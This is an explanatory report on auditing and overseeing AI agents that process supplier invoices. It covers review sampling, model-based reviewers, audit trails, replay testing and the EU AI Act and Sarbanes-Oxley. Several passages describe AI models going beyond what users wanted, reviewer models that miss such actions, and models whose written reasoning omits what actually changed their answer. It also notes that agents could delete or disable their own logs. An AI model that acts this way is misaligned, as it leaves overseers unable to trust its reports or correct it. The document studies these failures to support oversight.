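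The number of cases people must review depends partly on how well an agent's uncertainty matches its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 600 requests a day, that would be 235 reviews for the first and 178 for the second.

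Reviewing a random sample of cases can catch errors that AI sorting misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment reviews in the US food-assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases met the accuracy target in just 21 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to 27, because people could find kinds of error that the AI could not.

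Sampling is a poor way to stop individual faults. If the reviewer checks 30 random requests a day, she will find about one fault every three days. But if a software update makes the agent get 10% of requests wrong, there is a 96% chance that the first day's sample will include a fault. Sampling therefore suits invoices that the firm can still correct, and it helps the firm notice when the agent has changed.

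Delaying an action gives people time to object. A firm could let an agent change a supplier's bank details, notify the supplier at its old address, and hold all payments to the new account for five days. The real supplier could then report a forgery before any money moved. A delay is useful only if somebody is likely to learn something during it, and it causes problems when the firm urgently needs a spare part. Conditions can also change during the delay, as they did in the bank transfer test.

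The fourth option is to let a second model review the first one's actions. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. It did less well on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 such actions and blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, about one of the six daily faults in the payables department would get through, and the reviewer would wrongly block two or three good requests instead of 84. Performance on invoices could be quite different, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the tool where the stakes are high.

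A second reviewer adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as with two agents that run on the same model. If a person caught 70% of the faults that the second model missed, only about one fault every three days would remain. But those faults may be the ones that look right to everybody, such as a convincing letter about a price increase. Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewing model, so the agent can't persuade it to agree. The reviewing model still tended to recognise a dangerous action and then wrongly conclude that the user had consented to it. For the €420 difference, a second model that reads the same supplier's letter will probably accept it too. It would have a better chance of judging the difference correctly with evidence from elsewhere, such as the signed contract or the buyer's answer about whether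 he agreed to the price.

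## What audit trails do and do not show

Suppose an agent may accept price differences of up to €500 on its own, and on 20 March it accepts the €420 difference on the pump invoice. No approver sees the case. If the supplier had no right to the higher price, the firm will find out only if someone checks the records later, and what they can find will depend on which records the firm kept.

### Three records of one decision

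The accounting program keeps a log of changes to its data. The software that runs the agent can keep a trace, which lists the instructions and documents the language model received and the commands it sent. The model may also write out reasons for its decision, for example as a comment on the invoice. For the pumps, the three records might look like this:

| Record | Content | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
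|---|---|---|---|
| Log of changes | 20 March, 16:48: agent 12, acting for payables03, accepted a difference of €420. Invoice status changed from "on hold" to "ready to pay" | What changed, when and under which account | What the agent had read, and whether the price was right |
| Agent's trace | 16:47: opened the order, delivery receipt, invoice, contract and a supplier's letter announcing a 5% increase. 16:48: sent the command to accept €420 | What the agent looked up, what it received and what it tried to do | Which document made the difference |
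| Stated reasons | "The contract allows reasonable annual increases, and the supplier gave notice of 5%. The difference is within my limit." | Whether the contract and the letter support these statements | Whether these were the real reasons |

The log of changes is valuable because the program writes it, whatever the user types. The working paper *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, gives the example of an invoice for $120 with a posting date of 10 February and the required signatures. An auditor who saw only the finished invoice would have no reason to question it. The log shows that Mike entered it on 12 February for $100, and that John changed the amount to $120 twenty minutes later and signed it a minute after that.

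The trace is most useful for showing what the agent did not do. If it is complete, it shows that the agent never asked the buyer about the price or opened his mailbox, so the agent had no evidence that anyone at the firm had agreed to pay more. In this respect, a firm can know more about an agent's decision than about a clerk's, because a clerk might have heard about the increase over lunch and an auditor could not rule that out.

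A trace lists what the agent attempted, which may differ from what happened. If the connection failed just after the agent sent a command, the trace would show an error even though the accounting program had carried it out. The auditor therefore has to compare the trace with the program's log of changes.

All three records can also match when the decision was bad. None of them shows whether a 5% increase was reasonable, or whether the buyer had negotiated a fixed price of €210 for the whole year.

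### Violations the auditors had missed

Company logs contained unnoticed evidence of broken rules long before AI agents existed. *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) applied process mining to purchasing data from a leading global bank, whose internal auditors had already examined the same data with conventional methods. Process mining identified many transactions that the auditors had missed, including payments without approval, violations of segregation of duties and breaches of the bank's own procedures.

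*Process mining of event logs in internal auditing*, an earlier conference paper (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2012), reported much the same result at a major European financial services provider. The two papers are good evidence that professional auditors at a large firm with detailed records can miss such things, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because both may describe the same company.

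The working paper helps explain how violations escape notice, using 10,000 order lines from a European financial firm. Eight sequences of steps accounted for 91% of the lines, and every payment followed an invoice with the same reference number. Different people always carried out the two approval steps. In 21 cases, however, the person who released the order had also recorded the delivery. The firm had not set up its software to require different people for those two tasks.

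An auditor who drew 60 of those 10,000 lines at random would have had only a 12% chance of seeing even one of the 21. Sampling works much better for common problems. In the *Case Study* series, Handler and Preslmayr (2023) describe how they used process mining in an audit at the City of Vienna. Another part of the series (Fluxicon, 2023) reports that in about 7% of the cases, the invoice came first and staff placed the order only later. A random sample of 60 cases would almost certainly have included at least one of these. Fluxicon sells process-mining software, but the auditors worked for the city.

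The Vienna audit also found that in 1.4% of cases, staff had placed an order and then recorded nothing further. These orders appeared to have been cancelled, but nobody had entered the cancellation in the log. An agent checking for outstanding deliveries would have treated them as open.

Examining every case produces a list of deviations too long for people to feasibly inspect by hand, as Jans acknowledged in a discussion published by BPM Conference. Auditors then have to go back to sampling, or use software to help separate harmless exceptions from real anomalies. Too many false alarms can incapacitate an internal audit department, according to *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*. A language model could help with the sorting, but it may accept the same convincing letter that the agent accepted.

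A log of human staff's work can be useful even if nobody reads much of it. The working paper compares logs to surveillance cameras and suggests that deterrence may be their most important benefit, since people behave better when somebody might be watching. A firm can't count on deterring an agent, which has no job to lose. A log might still make the manager who sets the agent's limits more careful, but someone has to analyse it to find the agent's errors.

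### What the records leave out

If an agent works under a clerk's login, the change log records the decision under the clerk's name. The agent's trace may show that it sent the command, but only if the firm kept the trace and can match it to the log entry. Even a personal login doesn't prove who made an entry. As the working paper notes, employees log in once, not before every keystroke, so someone else could take over at the keyboard.

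A trace can also omit the instructions in force at the time. Suppose that until 18 March the agent had to ask the buyer about any price increase. That evening an administrator changed its instructions to let it accept any increase the contract allowed. The agent would then treat two identical invoices from 17 and 20 March differently. An auditor who had the documents but not the two versions of the instructions might blame the difference on an erratic model, when the administrator's change caused it.

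In *AGL-1*, a proposed model for governing AI in companies, Sure (2026) lists the minimum evidence to keep. It includes the sources and their versions, details of the model and prompt, the policy version, the tool calls, the status of any approval, and the agent's memory, meaning notes it carries over from earlier cases. An agent that had once stored the note "this supplier's increases are always agreed" might accept the €420 because of it. Without a record of when the note appeared and what it was based on, nobody could trace the mistake to its origin or find the other invoices the note affected. The list is sensible, but Sure has not tested whether auditors with all these records reach better conclusions.

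A firm's settings show which model it requested, but the vendor decides which model actually answers. Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, points out that the firm needs separate evidence of the version that served a request and depends on the vendor to report it.

A full trace may accurately record a wrong decision. In Sure's example, a customer-service agent finds a superseded company policy and follows it faithfully. The same could happen with the pumps if the agent opened last year's contract and missed an amendment that fixed the price. Every entry in the trace would be true, and an auditor would notice the problem only by knowing that the amendment existed, so a document's version matters as much as its name.

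These records are also of little use if the agent can change them. The working paper sets aside cases where the people under audit can alter the log, on the grounds that no kind of audit would be safe then. With agents, this can easily happen by accident. Many agents can write files, and if the trace is in a folder the agent can access, it might delete the trace while clearing space for new documents, without any intent to deceive.

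A firm can reduce this risk by sending each entry to a separate system, where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Somebody who controls both the entries and the fingerprints could replace them, so a copy of the fingerprints belongs elsewhere. The working paper describes a stricter proposal from 2004, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi suggested a "black box" for audits, a read-only record that a third party would control.

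Switching off the log has the same effect as deleting it. Comprehensive logging takes computing power, and the working paper observes that companies often turn part of it off. Permission to change the logging settings therefore belongs to the fifth degree of authority, along with permission to change approval limits. An agent that handles invoices does not need it.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

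The model's own explanation is the easiest of the three records to read, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested such explanations in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

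The percentages are a poor guide to what an agent would do in an accounts department now, because much better models have since replaced both models and exam questions with planted hints differ from invoices. But the experiment does show that a fluent, relevant explanation can omit what changed the answer. In the pump example, the agent might cite the contract when a sentence in the supplier's letter asking for prompt payment had determined its decision.

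People also make their decisions sound more orderly than they were. But an auditor can question a clerk, who may remember a phone call or contradict herself. Questioning an agent a month later is less useful because, unless it has kept a memory of the case, it can only read the trace the auditor already has and write a new explanation that fits.

A better method is to change the evidence and rerun the case with the agent disconnected from the real accounting program. Each version has to be run repeatedly because the model's output is partly random. Suppose the agent accepts the difference in 19 of 20 runs with the supplier's letter in the file, and in 18 of 20 without it. The letter then had little effect, even if the agent cites it every time. If the agent accepts in only two of 20 runs without the letter, the supplier's own statement was enough to release the money, and the firm should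 require other evidence.

This takes too much effort to do for every invoice, but a firm could do it for a few typical exceptions before raising the agent's limit. For the rest, the stated reasons are best used as claims to check. For example, a clerk can confirm in a minute that "the contract allows reasonable annual increases," whether or not that was why the agent accepted.

### Linking the task, the authority and the result

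When the records are in different systems, an auditor may spend more time matching them than reading them. Hong's AZOWL gives each accepted task an identifier and links the other records to that identifier: who was allowed to create the task, which program took it on, what a person approved, and a receipt from the system where the action took effect. For the pumps, an auditor could use one number to find the clerk's delegation, the €500 limit, the agent's command and the accounting program's confirmation.

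The receipt matters most when a task fails partway. In one of Hong's tests, the service carried out a delivery, but the worker program stopped before it got the reply. If the service allowed a lookup by the original identifier, a new worker found the receipt and did not repeat the delivery. Otherwise, the system stopped and left the matter to a person.

Hong compared AZOWL with an application built on LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for agents, in 28 runs with made-up cases. Both behaved correctly. For example, neither sent a report when the delivery address had changed after a person approved it. The tests therefore give no reason to think that AZOWL controls agents better than a well-configured alternative. Its advantage may be that developers can reuse the same controls in several applications. Each system ran each case only once, and every action that changed anything went to a simulated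 service.

Hong also describes a few tasks on live systems, one of which shows the limits of a complete chain. An agent produced a report after a person had approved it, and four downloaded files matched their fingerprints. A review still raised problems with the number of evidence rows and the lack of a label identifying the data as synthetic. The matching fingerprints showed that nobody had altered the files, but not that the content was right.

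Linked records would help most with questions about authority. An auditor could list every difference the agent accepted and confirm that a valid delegation covered each one, including the €420. The buyer would still have to determine whether the firm owed the money.

### The cost of finding out late

Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If the firm checks at the end of each day, it finds the problem after about four faulty invoices. If it checks every 20 working days, it finds the problem after about 80. If each error is a €420 overcharge, the firm has accepted €1,680 in overcharges in the first case and €33,600 in the second.

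The timing of payments makes the difference larger. The firm accepted the pump invoice on 20 March and paid it on 2 April, 13 days later. If other invoices take as long, a daily check finds the faults before the firm pays, and a clerk can put the invoices back on hold. With a check every 20 working days, or about four weeks, the firm would already have paid more than half of the 80 and would have to ask the suppliers for the money back.

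A reviewer who checked 30 of the 400 invoices at random each day would take about four days on average to find the first error, by which time the agent would have made about 15. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the invoices checked.

A simple program could check the trace each day and list every price difference that the agent accepted without confirmation from the buyer. The pump invoice would be on the list the same evening. The program only has to find cases where the agent didn't ask anyone who knew about the agreement, so it doesn't have to judge whether 5% is reasonable. It would miss other kinds of fault, such as a delivery receipt with the wrong quantity.

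Some errors have no obvious point at which someone would notice them. If an agent wrongly rejects an invoice, the supplier will soon complain because it is waiting for its money, but a supplier overpaid through a wrongly accepted invoice has little reason to. A firm that relies on complaints to find errors would therefore think a lenient agent is more accurate than it is.

### Replaying past cases

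An auditor who doubts a decision by an ordinary program can rerun the program on the same data and see whether the result is the same. This may be impossible with an agent. If an agent handled an invoice in March, the vendor may have since withdrawn the model, the contract folder may have new files, and someone may have rewritten the agent's instructions.

Even if all of these are preserved, the agent may answer differently on another run. If it accepts the €420 in 17 of 20 reruns, the auditor learns that acceptance was typical of that version. This helps the auditor decide whether other invoices need a second look, but it doesn't establish what happened inside the model on 20 March.

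Replay is more promising as a regular test of the current agent. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026) describe a system that combines the two uses. The system, AIOS, is a product of their employer, Zafin, which makes software for banks. It stores the exact prompt and output for each turn of an agent's work, so a supervisor can look up what the model received. Each workflow has a fixed order of steps and fixed points at which a person must approve, and Zafin keeps old versions of it. The agent chooses its own approach within each step.

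Daya and colleagues argue that scheduled replay makes oversight defensible when there is too much work for people to review every item. AIOS repeats evaluations on fixed sets of cases, partly to detect drift in an agent's performance. The idea suits a payables department where staff can't reread 400 invoices a day, since a few hundred old ones are enough for a test.

The results do not show whether the system works. The case study covers 49 requests for changes to Zafin's own software, none related to purchasing. Developers and their supervisors estimated that AIOS saved 53% of the effort on average, but there was no comparison group. People still stepped in about three times per request. The paper states that the controls remained intact, but it doesn't report how often a replay gave a different outcome or revealed a fault. All six authors are Zafin employees, so the paper is best read as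 a description of what such a system can record.

The size of the test set limits what replay can detect. Suppose the firm keeps 200 past exceptions and runs them whenever the vendor updates the model. If the error rate has risen from 1% to 10%, the new version will get about 20 wrong instead of two, which is easy to notice. If the rate has risen only to 2%, it will get about four wrong, which could easily be chance. At 400 invoices a day, that smaller increase would still mean four more faulty invoices daily.

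The answers in the test set must also be right, so the firm should add the pump invoice only after the buyer has confirmed what he agreed to. The set won't include a supplier's new trick, because it covers only the kinds of problem the firm has already found. Replay can show that an update has made the agent worse at familiar cases, but the firm still needs to check new invoices separately.

### What the law requires

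Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use such systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. For hiring systems, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027. The firm would then have to keep logs for an agent that ranks job applicants. The Act would not require logs for the agent that accepted the €420, because matching invoices is not on its list of high-risk uses.

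In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion. Most companies use a framework from COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing associations, which calls for regular evaluation of the controls. A log that nobody examines would do little to support such an assessment. In *Does Process Mining Add to Internal Auditing?*, Jans, Depaire and Vanhoof (2011) report that process mining at a multinational financial institution identified more problems with these controls than the traditional audit did.

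The Act doesn't distinguish between an agent and a clerk, so a company that delegates a control to an agent still has to show that the control worked. This is easy for a fixed limit, because the log of settings can show that the limit was €500 all year, and the log of changes can show that the agent accepted nothing above it. It is much harder to show that the agent properly examined each difference below the limit. A written reason on every invoice doesn't show this, because the agent would write one either way. An auditor would get better evidence by checking a sample of the accepted differences against the contracts and with the buyers.

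The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, has amended its standards on audit evidence to cover technology-assisted analysis, including the analysis of whole logs. The amendments apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. They require auditors to consider whether unusual items picked out by software point to an error in the accounts or a weakness in the controls. They were not written for AI agents.

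Neither law guarantees that records will be kept for as long as someone might need them. Accounting and tax laws generally require firms to keep invoices for years, so an auditor who asks two years later why the firm paid €8,820 would still find the invoice, and probably the entry showing that the difference was accepted. But the trace, which includes the letter the agent read and the instructions it followed, may no longer exist unless the firm decided to keep it.
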